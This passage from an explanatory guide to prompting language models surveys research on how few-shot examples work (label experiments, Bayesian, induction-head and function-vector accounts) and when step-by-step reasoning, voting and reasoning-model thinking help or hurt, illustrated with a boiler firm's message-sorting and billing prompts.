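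Pan and colleagues compared the treatments on 16 datasets, using GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT models in many sizes. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples. With meaningless labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, but large ones kept improving with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers for labels as with the real names. Recognition thus appears even in small models and changes little with model size or prompt length, while learning needs a large model and benefits from more examples.

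How far learning from examples can override earlier training is less settled. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned reversed labels to some extent, including models that Jerry Wei and colleagues would count as small. But the models remained much less certain than with normal labels, and the gap had stopped closing by the time the context window was full. Explaining the reversal in an added instruction helped at first but later made no difference. Accuracy alone can therefore hide the effect that earlier associations still have on a model's probabilities.

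The two abilities may interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during pretraining and found that they competed, and that stronger competition was associated with worse few-shot results. They also combined two small models, which together outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

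### The Bayesian account

Experiments with labels show which information matters but not how a model might combine it. One proposal is that the model acts as if it were working out which task produced the examples. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), this idea began with Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. If *S* is the set of examples, *x* the new question and *y* a possible answer, then

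$$p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_{t} p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid S)$$

The sum runs over every task *t* the model might be facing. The model's output is a weighted average of the answers to the question under each task, with weights *p(t | S)*. The examples affect the output only through these weights. By Bayes' rule, each weight is proportional to the task's probability before the examples, multiplied by the probability of each example in turn under that task.

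Suppose the labels in a two-label prompt could either depend on sentiment, which is the intended task, or be unrelated to the text. Before any examples, the first possibility has a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8. Each example's label has a probability of 0.9 if labels depend on sentiment and 0.5 if they are unrelated to the text. The odds on the intended task start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each example multiplies them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After four examples, the odds are 0.25 × 1.8⁴, or about 2.62, which is a probability of about 0.72.

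| Examples | Probability of the intended task | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The last column applies the formula to a new review, again using 0.9 and 0.5 as the chances of the right answer under the two tasks. The examples here shift weight to an ability the model already had and teach it nothing about sentiment. After eight examples, almost all the weight has shifted.

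By the same arithmetic, a wrong label divides the odds of the intended task by 5, because its probability is 0.1 under that task and 0.5 under the rival. With four right labels and four wrong ones, the intended task would have a probability of about 0.004. If labels were the only evidence, random labels would severely hurt performance, but Min and colleagues found that they often barely hurt it. Most of the evidence must then come from other sources, such as the texts and the label names, which indicate a sentiment task however they are paired. This fits the theory of Xie and colleagues, who prove that, under their assumptions, the error shrinks as each example gets longer, because the input text also helps to identify the task.

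In their example, a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. Ordinary biographies don't jump between people like this, but a model that has read many of them can still find what the lines have in common and continue with "Polish". The proof shows that this works when the evidence inside each example outweighs the confusion caused by the jumps between examples.

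Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small models trained on artificial text, in which each document followed one of five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Extra examples did not help a model trained on a single pattern, and the model failed when a prompt used a pattern absent from training. This last result fits recognition well but is hard to reconcile with the private messages, where larger models did learn something new. One way to reconcile them is to count "use whatever link these pairs show" as a task that a model can recognize. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call task learning may be an advanced form of recognition in this sense.

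Example order is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. A simple Bayesian learner would ignore the order of independent examples, because multiplying by 1.8 and then dividing by 5 gives the same result as doing it the other way round. But in the artificial-text experiments, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had models including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4 invent further data points before making predictions on three synthetic problems. Invented data add no information, because they come from the model itself, so a Bayesian learner's predictions should stay the same on average. The models' predictions often held steady over short runs of invented data but drifted over longer ones, so Falck and colleagues rejected the Bayesian hypothesis.

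Their test assumes data whose order carries no meaning, such as the results of patients in a drug trial. Order matters in ordinary text, so a model trained on text may also treat the order of examples as meaningful. The result therefore rules out the model being an exact Bayesian learner for unordered data, but the model may still roughly resemble one.

Some of that resemblance shows up in newer models. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) added one example at a time to a fixed prompt and measured the probability the model had given each example's label beforehand. The lower that probability, the more the model's answers shifted towards the label, much as a wrong label in the worked example moves the odds more than a right one. They used this to correct label bias, which raised average accuracy over eight datasets by 4.59% on Qwen2.5 3B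 and 3.54% on the 7B version. They also found an overall shift away from the most recent label, the opposite of the bias that Zhao and colleagues saw in GPT-3.

### Induction heads

The Bayesian formula describes how a model's outputs relate to its inputs. Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that compute those outputs. These models are transformers, a type of network in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers.

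*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies a pair of attention heads in different layers that together continue a repeated sequence. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer, the induction head, gives most of its attention weight to "sat", because its record matches "cat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next word. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

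The boiler prompt ends with "Group:", which was followed earlier in the prompt by Urgent, Soon and Routine. Induction heads would therefore raise the probability of all three labels. This would help to explain why a few examples are enough to fix the format of an answer, and why GPT-3 tended to repeat answers from its examples. Exact copying can't determine which of the three labels to give. The heads would also have to match messages that are similar but not identical, and Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads do match text loosely in this way.

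Their evidence comes from following 34 models through training. Early in training, induction heads formed at the same time as the models suddenly became better at using earlier text. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of that ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and they called it circumstantial. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test on artificial token sequences. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing and badly damaged one with 3 billion, while removing the same number of other heads did little.

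### Function vectors

Predicting repeated tokens is not the same as answering few-shot questions. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues, working separately, looked at few-shot prompts directly and found that a model condenses the task into a compact set of numbers, a function vector or task vector. Adding those numbers to the model's computation can make it perform the task with no examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used Todd and colleagues' method to find the heads responsible:

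1. Run many correct few-shot prompts for one task, such as giving the colour of a fruit, and average the output of one attention head.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

If the probability rises a lot, the head must be carrying information about the task, because the shuffled prompt no longer supplies it.

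Yin and Steinhardt then compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights. They gave each model ten examples per question on 19 tasks and disabled one type of head at a time. Disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads also seemed to reduce it, but some heads partly do both jobs. When they kept the strongest function-vector heads active, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion weights reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads.

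The pattern was reversed in most of the models on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which explains much of the conflict between the two findings. Induction heads help a model predict running text, while few-shot accuracy depends mostly on function vectors. Many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps a model develop the more complex mechanism.

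### The resemblance to gradient descent

A third proposal is that the model uses the examples as training data. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) and other groups argued that a transformer can achieve the same effect on a small model within its internal calculations, while its own weights stay fixed.

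The idea is easiest to see with a simple rule that predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by a number *w*. Start with *w* = 0 and take one step of size η to reduce the squared error on the examples (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*). The prediction for a new *x* is then

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{i} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This is a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Attention does something very similar when it compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up their contents. After one step of size 0.1 on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), *w* becomes 1 and the prediction for *x* = 3 is 3. The correct answer is 6, because the true rule doubles *x*. A second step would raise *w* to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and a transformer with more layers can take more steps.

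Small transformers trained only on problems like this do seem to behave this way. But Jerry Wei and colleagues note that this work used simple settings and no training on language, and Kossen and colleagues objected in 2023 that the arguments for large models were largely theoretical. Kossen and colleagues' own results are also evidence that large models do not closely match this behaviour. A learner that kept fitting its examples would eventually accept reversed labels, but the models they tested levelled off. When the researchers switched between normal and reversed labels halfway through a prompt, in either order, the models favoured whichever kind was closer to the question. The formula above treats every example the same wherever it appears. A learner that took the examples one at a time could favour the later ones, but that would not explain why the models levelled off.

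The gradient and Bayesian accounts may apply under different training conditions. Qiu and colleagues cite work by Raventós and colleagues in which transformers trained on few kinds of task behaved like Bayesian estimators, while those trained on many behaved more like ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a line to data. A language model's training text is far more varied than the tasks in either case.

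### Examples that increase the use of what a model already represents

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of examples that is neither recognising a known task nor learning a new mapping in the usual sense. The researchers placed the names of fruits on a hidden map, such as a four-by-four grid. They gave the model only a list of the fruits passed on a random walk of 48 to 80 steps. They then showed it a few pairs in which one fruit lay two places to the right of the other, and asked it to complete a new pair. To answer from the map, the model would have to work out the layout from the walk.

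Models did badly when the prompt contained only one such map. Matsutani and colleagues then added up to 32 solved examples before it, each with the fruits in different places so that the model couldn't reuse an answer. Accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 models and on all five map shapes in the main test, and the finding extended to nine models from seven families.

They then looked for the map inside the model by training a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal numbers, to tell which fruits were neighbours. The probe did equally well whether the prompt had no solved cases or 32, so the solved cases had not given the model a better map. They did change where the map was stored. The internal numbers moved in a consistent direction, and a probe trained on prompts with solved cases could not read the map from prompts without them. Compared with erasing a random part of the same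 size, erasing the map also damaged the answers more when solved cases were present. The solved cases had made the answers depend more on information the model had already worked out.

Matsutani and colleagues say that this is only part of the improvement, because the cases also let models take shortcuts such as ruling out candidates. The internal measurements come from fairly small models, but the experiment shows that a model can fail a question even when it has the information it needs, which matters for any claim about what a model cannot do.

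### Which account explains which practical fact

Task recognition best explains why examples with wrong labels can still help by showing the layout and the label names. It also explains why the benefit of examples often levels off quickly, since more examples add little once the task is clear. Min and colleagues saw little gain beyond eight examples. When accuracy keeps rising with dozens or hundreds of examples, as it can when there are many possible labels, the model is more likely to be learning which labels go with which inputs.

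The Bayesian account also helps explain why correct examples can do harm, as with the negated film reviews that Qiu and colleagues used. They apply the same formula but let *t* cover more than the task, so correct examples can still shift weight towards a poor way of reading plain reviews.

None of the accounts fully explains the effect of order. Kossen and colleagues' finding that examples closer to the query count for more fits GPT-3's bias towards the last label. But Tan and colleagues saw the opposite bias in Qwen2.5, and misleading examples hurt Llama 3.1 8B most when they came first. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the model, so prompt writers have to test it.

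Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels such as A and B more slowly than normal ones but faster than reversed ones. Neutral names may therefore work better when a firm's categories contradict the everyday meaning of their names. The boiler firm's idea of Urgent mostly agrees with common usage, so changing the word would probably do more harm than good.

The firm can also run the random-label test on its own prompt by shuffling the labels in its six examples and sorting the hundred old messages again. If accuracy barely changes, the examples are mainly showing the task and the format, and a clear instruction might do that with fewer tokens. If accuracy drops sharply, the model is relying on how the examples pair messages with labels, and a single mislabelled example could cause mistakes. Careful label checking still matters with a stronger model, since larger models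 followed the pairings more closely in these experiments.

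## Asking the model to reason step by step

The boiler firm also has to write bills, and its engineers leave short notes about each visit. To get from a note to a total, a model has to work out how long the visit took, convert that into charging units, apply a discount and add everything up. Sorting a message took a single judgement, but here a slip at any point spoils the result. A prompt that asks for steps could look like this:

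```
Work out the customer's bill from the engineer's note.
Labour costs £18 for each quarter of an hour, or part of one.
Customers on a service plan get 10% off parts.
Everyone else also pays a call-out fee of £60.
```

Note: Got there 9.10, away by 10.50. New fan, £85. She's on the plan.

Work through the bill step by step. Then write the total on a
last line of its own, in this form:
Total: £0.00
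```

The visit lasted 100 minutes, so the customer pays for seven quarter-hours, or £126. The fan costs £76.50 after the discount, which makes the total £202.50. If the model writes these figures down, it can use them in later steps.

Anyone writing a prompt like this has five things to settle:

1. Decide whether the task needs steps. Arithmetic and logic usually do, while most sorting and looking up of facts does not.
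2. Send the model the plain question and see whether it already reasons before it answers.
3. If it doesn't, choose between a bare request for steps and worked examples that contain them.
4. Have the model put its final answer in a fixed place after the reasoning.
5. Decide whether one attempt is enough. The alternative is sampling and voting, which means drawing several chains of thought for the same question and taking the most common answer.

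In 2022, models usually answered at once unless the prompt led them to do otherwise, so research began with the third decision.

### Worked examples or a bare request

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used them for four of their five sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems answered correctly, first with examples that contained only the answers and then with examples that also showed the steps. The GPT-3 model sizes are presumed.

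| Model | Weights | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and their scores fell. Wei and colleagues concluded that steps help only at around 100 billion weights, although PaLM had already tripled its score at 62 billion. The threshold has dropped a long way since. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B from 67.3% to 81.4% with a bare request for steps. (CoT is short for chain of thought.)

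Steps also helped more on harder problems. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without steps on problems that take one operation, but steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, whose problems take several. Wei and colleagues expected steps to help most when the task is hard and has several stages, the model is large, and making models larger has done little to improve their direct answers.

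Kojima and colleagues then replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 solved 17.7% of the problems when it got the plain question and 78.7% when the sentence was added. On GSM8K, the sentence raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%. Two worked examples did only slightly better on GSM8K, at 41.3%. Eight examples that showed the steps reached 48.7%, while eight without steps reached only 15.6%, so most of the benefit came from the steps and not from having examples. The sentence did not help where there was little to work out. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

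Good worked examples are harder to write than they look. Three members of Wei and colleagues' team each wrote out steps for the same examples. On a coin-flip tracking task, Google's LaMDA model scored 99.6% with one person's version and 71.4% with another's. For reversing a list of five items, two members of the team could not write an example that worked, while a third wrote one that led to a perfect score. Kojima and colleagues report that worked examples are much less useful when they show a different type of question from the one the model has to answer.

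A request without examples is therefore the better first try. Worked examples help when the model reasons but uses the wrong method. If a model kept charging the boiler firm's customers for 6.67 quarter-hours instead of seven, one worked bill would show it how to round. A clearer instruction might also work, and it is safer with reasoning models, whose scores fell in the tests by Wang, Liang and colleagues when the prompt included other people's full solutions.

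### Keeping the answer apart from the reasoning

A program that uses the model's answer needs it separated from the reasoning. Kojima and colleagues ran the model twice for each question. The first run produced the reasoning, and for the second they sent back the question and the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They took the first number in the reply as the answer. This method was crude, since it counted a reply of "probably 375 and 376" as 375. With current models, asking for the answer on a labelled last line usually makes the second run unnecessary.

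The answer has to come after the reasoning, because reasoning that follows an answer cannot improve it. Pushkin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a problem about mixing two drinks, in which the correct amount of water is 15 litres. The model opened with "16 liters", reached 15 in its working and then continued until it returned to 16. A developer can cause the same problem by accident when asking for structured output, by listing the answer field before the explanation field.

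Careless answer extraction can also distort a measurement. GSM8K's own solutions put a special mark before the final number, and Pushkin and colleagues first used a program that searched for this mark. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.0%. When they then asked the model to state just the final number from the same solutions, the score was 86.9%. The model had solved most of the problems but left out the mark. With 16 examples, the score from the second method fell slightly to 84.5%, while the score from the mark search rose to 81.1%, which could be mistaken for the model learning arithmetic from the examples.

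Reasoning models are designed to return their reasoning separately from the answer. OpenAI warns developers not to assume that the answer is the first item in the output, because the output can also contain data about the reasoning.

### Sampling and voting

A chain of thought can contain a wrong step and still read well. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile cycle ride, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. When the researchers sampled its tokens at random instead, two of its chains reached the right answer, 25, through different steps. They reasoned that correct chains tend to agree on an answer more than faulty ones do, so the most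 common answer is likely to be right.

How good a bet depends on the odds for each chain. Suppose that only two answers are in play and that each chain is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A vote of five is right when at least three of the chains are:

$$\binom{5}{3}\,0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}\,0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68$$

Taking a majority vote over five samples raises a 60% chance of a correct answer to 68%, but it lowers a 40% chance to 32%, because voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. With 41 samples, the two figures would be about 90% and 10%.

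Voting works better on questions with many possible answers. If every wrong chain gives a different wrong answer, two right chains out of five are enough for the right answer to win. The last column of this table counts only these outright wins, not ties.

| Chance that one chain is right | Vote of five, one rival answer | Vote of five, wrong answers all different |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 26% |
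| 40% | 32% | 66% |
| 60% | 68% | 91% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% |

This is how voting can help a model that usually fails. On GSM8K, where answers are numbers, it raised LaMDA's accuracy from 17.1% to 27.7%. But the chances in the table are for a single question. A model that scores 60% on a whole benchmark may get the same 60% of questions right on every attempt, in which case voting won't change its score.

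With 40 samples per question, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, though Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain. The method also worked without examples, raising PaLM's score from 43.0% to 69.2% when the prompt only asked for steps. Giving more weight to chains with higher probability brought no improvement, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions. Varying the prompt helped less than varying the reasoning. On LaMDA, voting over 40 different orders of the examples, with one greedy answer for each, reached only 19.2%.

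On some tasks where steps had lowered the score, voting raised it above the score for direct answers. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with steps and 88.4% with steps and voting. The comparison favors voting, because it uses 40 attempts and the direct method uses only one.

Wang and colleagues found that the share of chains that agree on an answer closely tracked accuracy. The boiler firm could therefore generate five chains for each bill and pass the bill to a person whenever their answers differ. This wouldn't work for letters to customers, because no two letters would match. Each extra chain also costs about as much to generate as the first.

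### Tasks where steps help

Most of the early successes were in mathematics, but people soon asked models to reason step by step on every kind of task. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, checked whether that was justified. Of 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024, they found 110 that compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers, making 1,218 comparisons in total. Reasoning step by step added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or following a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 with direct answers to 56.8 with steps. Even that small gain came with extra computation, because a chain of thought uses more than a direct answer does.

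Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. Scores rose by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K but hardly changed on questions about commonsense and reading comprehension. However, ten of the models improved significantly on StrategyQA, whose questions need breaking into parts, and six improved on a set of puzzles that includes murder mysteries.

Sprague and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning on MMLU, which was useful because it mixes many subjects. They split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Questions with the sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning step by step. A prompt writer can make a similar check by reading a few of a model's chains of thought. If they contain no calculation and no formal rules to apply, the steps are probably not helping much.

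Their last experiment separated planning from execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people, overstating the true number by 20%. Planning means turning this into the equation 1.2 × true number = 48, and execution means solving it to get 40. The researchers had models write their plan as a Python program or as logical formulas. The model then answered directly from the plan, worked through it in steps, or passed it to software that could run it.

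For many models and datasets, having a plan produced less than half of the gain. Carrying out the plan step by step added much more, especially in mathematics, and the software did better still in most cases. The steps therefore largely substitute for a calculator. The boiler firm could use the model only for the part that needs language, which is reading the engineer's note and returning the number of minutes, the price of the parts and whether the customer is on the plan. A spreadsheet could then do the arithmetic, so nobody would have to check the model's multiplication.

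### Tasks where steps hurt

Sprague and colleagues showed where reasoning step by step is a waste. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where it makes models perform worse. They took six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they think in words, and tested models on them with and without steps.

The first used strings of letters generated by an invented grammar, a set of hidden rules about which letters may follow which. The model saw 15 strings that obeyed the rules and had to judge whether a new one did too. Half of the new strings had one letter changed. People can do this fairly well without being able to explain how. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned step by step, while guessing would score 50%. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. The paper's headline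 figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o on a subset of the problems. The drop within GPT-4o is better evidence because it compares a model with itself.

The second task was to pick out a face from five similar ones. All six models scored lower when asked to reason step by step. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, presumably because descriptions such as "brown hair" fitted every face.

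The third is the most useful for anyone writing prompts. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o learned the whole list in 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it needed 12.5, and often hadn't finished when the test ended after 15. Its accuracy stuck at about eight out of ten because it kept arriving at the general rule and missing the exceptions. Step-by-step reasoning did no harm when Liu and colleagues firmly told the model to match licence plates, so the problem was what it reasoned about.

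On the other three tasks, the models' results did not match people's. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions about logical inconsistency, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water. It usually helped models choose the best of four flats from long lists of features, which overload a person's memory but fit easily in a context window.

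The rule of thumb correctly predicted harm in only three of six tasks, but step-by-step reasoning does harm so rarely that this is still useful evidence. Liu and colleagues compared their results with random samples from Sprague and colleagues' data, and none of 100,000 samples had as large an average drop. The boiler firm's rule for urgent messages is structured like the vehicle task. A message about a dead boiler is normally labelled Soon, with an exception for babies and ill people. A model that concludes "broken but not dangerous" could miss the mother on oxygen. If the firm asks for steps there, it should tell the model to check for the exception first.

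### Models that already reason

By 2025 many models wrote out steps without being asked, which changed what asking could add. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School measured this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). They asked eight models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation or thinking, another said "Think step by step", and a third gave neither instruction.

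In the five models that were not reasoning models, asking for steps generally raised the average score compared with direct answers, by 13.5% in Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4.4% gain in GPT-4o-mini could have been due to chance. Replies took 35% to 600% longer, an extra 5 to 15 seconds.

Because Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times, they could also count the questions that a model got right every time. By this standard Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gained 10.1%, but GPT-4o showed no significant change and the rest got worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro down 17.2%. Step-by-step reasoning had introduced occasional errors on questions that the models otherwise answered reliably. The measure is strict, since a model that is right 97% of the time on a question has only a 47% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row. How much this consistency matters depends on the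 use. A student revising for an exam would take the higher average, but a firm that sends out thousands of bills may prefer a model that never gets the simple ones wrong.

Asking the three reasoning models to reason step by step did little to help. The average score rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini but fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly every time also fell, by 13.1%. Replies took 20% to 80% longer, an increase of 10 to 20 seconds.

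Part of the gain in the ordinary models comes from the choice of baseline, because the direct prompt forbade steps that the models might have written anyway. Meincke and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning had little effect on models that already reasoned by default. The safest lesson from their work is that a line such as "just give the answer", added to keep replies short, can prevent useful reasoning in a model that has no separate thinking stage.

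Pushkin and colleagues asked whether worked examples had also lost their value. They tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K: Mathstral 7B, which was tuned for mathematics; Qwen2.5 7B, a general model with some strength in reasoning; and Llama 3.1 8B, a general model without that strength. The rows with examples give the best result across prompts with 1 to 16 examples.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
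|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| A bare request for steps | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Worked examples from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Worked examples the model wrote itself | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Prompting Mathstral with human-written solutions lowered its score by almost ten points compared with no prompt. The model's own solutions, which the researchers kept only if the final answer was right, lowered it far less and sometimes raised it. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that examples force a model to imitate an unfamiliar style, which interferes with solving the problem if the model can already reason without them.

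There is little evidence that this is because models are getting better, which is the explanation in the paper's title. Qwen was the strongest of the three on this test, yet dataset examples lowered its score by only a point. Mathstral's special training seems to matter more than general strength. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and none is a reasoning model. The practical warning still holds, because developers often publish GSM8K scores obtained using examples from the dataset, and for a model like Mathstral such a score is too low.

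### Turning thinking on and off

With current reasoning models, the nearest equivalent to asking for steps is switching on the model's thinking. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares results with thinking on and off on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Over 1,037 questions, thinking added 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. All of Claude's gain came from the logical reasoning questions, where its score rose by 3.9 points, while its reading comprehension score changed by 0.2. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues had found that asking for steps had almost no benefit on LSAT questions. Thinking learned in training may therefore help with some problems where prompted steps did not, though the models in the later test were also much stronger.

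Other tests from 2026 found that thinking sometimes lowered scores. *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers tasks on individual characters, such as checking whether a string reads the same backwards. Given one example, Qwen3.6 27B did better with thinking off, while Gemma 4 31B scored about the same either way. *BrainBench* (2026) consists of commonsense trick questions. Extended thinking helped when the answer depended on what a speaker intended, but hurt on some questions about simple physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

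Accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). On trivial problems, reasoning models may write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary ones for a marginal gain. The fall in accuracy doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes mistakes, since harder questions lead to both. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) offers better evidence that length does harm. On questions about what the people in a story believe, long reasoning was associated with failure, and capping its length reduced the problem.

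That paper also found models working backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them. Having the model reason first and then match its conclusion to the options countered this. A prompt writer can do the same by withholding the options until the model has reached a conclusion.

### What developers advise now

Telling a reasoning model not to reason doesn't always work. The 2026 survey cites cases in which models reasoned despite an instruction to answer directly, or discarded a correct answer they had been given and started reasoning again. Developers instead point users to the effort setting. In its guide for GPT-5.5, OpenAI sets effort separately for each request and uses "low" in its sample code. OpenAI recommends reasoning models for complex tasks and multi-step planning, but says they are generally slower and more expensive.

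Thinking is always on in some Anthropic models, so users can't repeat the on-and-off comparison with them and have to compare effort levels instead. Anthropic used to let developers set a fixed limit on thinking tokens, but its models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject that setting.

Prompts still have some influence over how much these models think. If a model thinks too often, Anthropic suggests telling it that thinking adds delay and is worth it only when it will clearly improve the answer. If a model keeps revisiting its decisions, Anthropic suggests telling it to pick an approach and stay with it unless new information contradicts it. Anthropic also advises users of Claude Opus 4.6 to tone down old instructions that urged thoroughness, because they can now make the model too thorough.

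Developers' own prompts also still include requests to reason. For long tasks in which GPT-5.5 uses tools, OpenAI's sample text instructs the model to plan extensively before each use of a tool and to reflect on the result. Anthropic recommends something similar after a tool returns its results. Unlike a general "think step by step", these instructions specify when to think and what about, as did the instruction to match licence plates.

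If the boiler firm moved its billing to a reasoning model, it would delete the request to reason step by step from its prompt and keep the charging rules and the fixed last line. It could then run a few dozen old bills at low reasoning effort and raise the effort only if some totals were wrong.

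## Why writing out steps changes the answer

A model that works through one of the boiler firm's bills differs from one that answers at once mainly in how many operations it can carry out one after another. Both have the same weights and read the same note. A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, 32 in Llama 2 7B, so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. Each layer builds on the results of the one below. But every token the model writes becomes new input at the bottom layer. If that token contains an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it, so written steps make the whole computation longer.

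### Three cups and a ball

Suppose a ball is under cup 2 of three cups, and someone swaps the cups in pairs:

| Cups swapped | Ball before | Ball after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |

A model that has to give the final position at once must work through all five swaps in a single pass. Each position depends on the one before it, so a model that handles one swap per layer needs the result from a lower layer before it can handle the next swap. With 32 layers, it could handle at most 32 swaps. It could handle more by merging neighbouring swaps. For example, the first two swaps together move whatever is under cup 1 to cup 3, cup 2 to cup 1 and cup 3 to cup 2. One layer could merge every neighbouring pair at the same time, so five rounds of merging would cover 32 swaps and ten would cover 1,024. But the number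 of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

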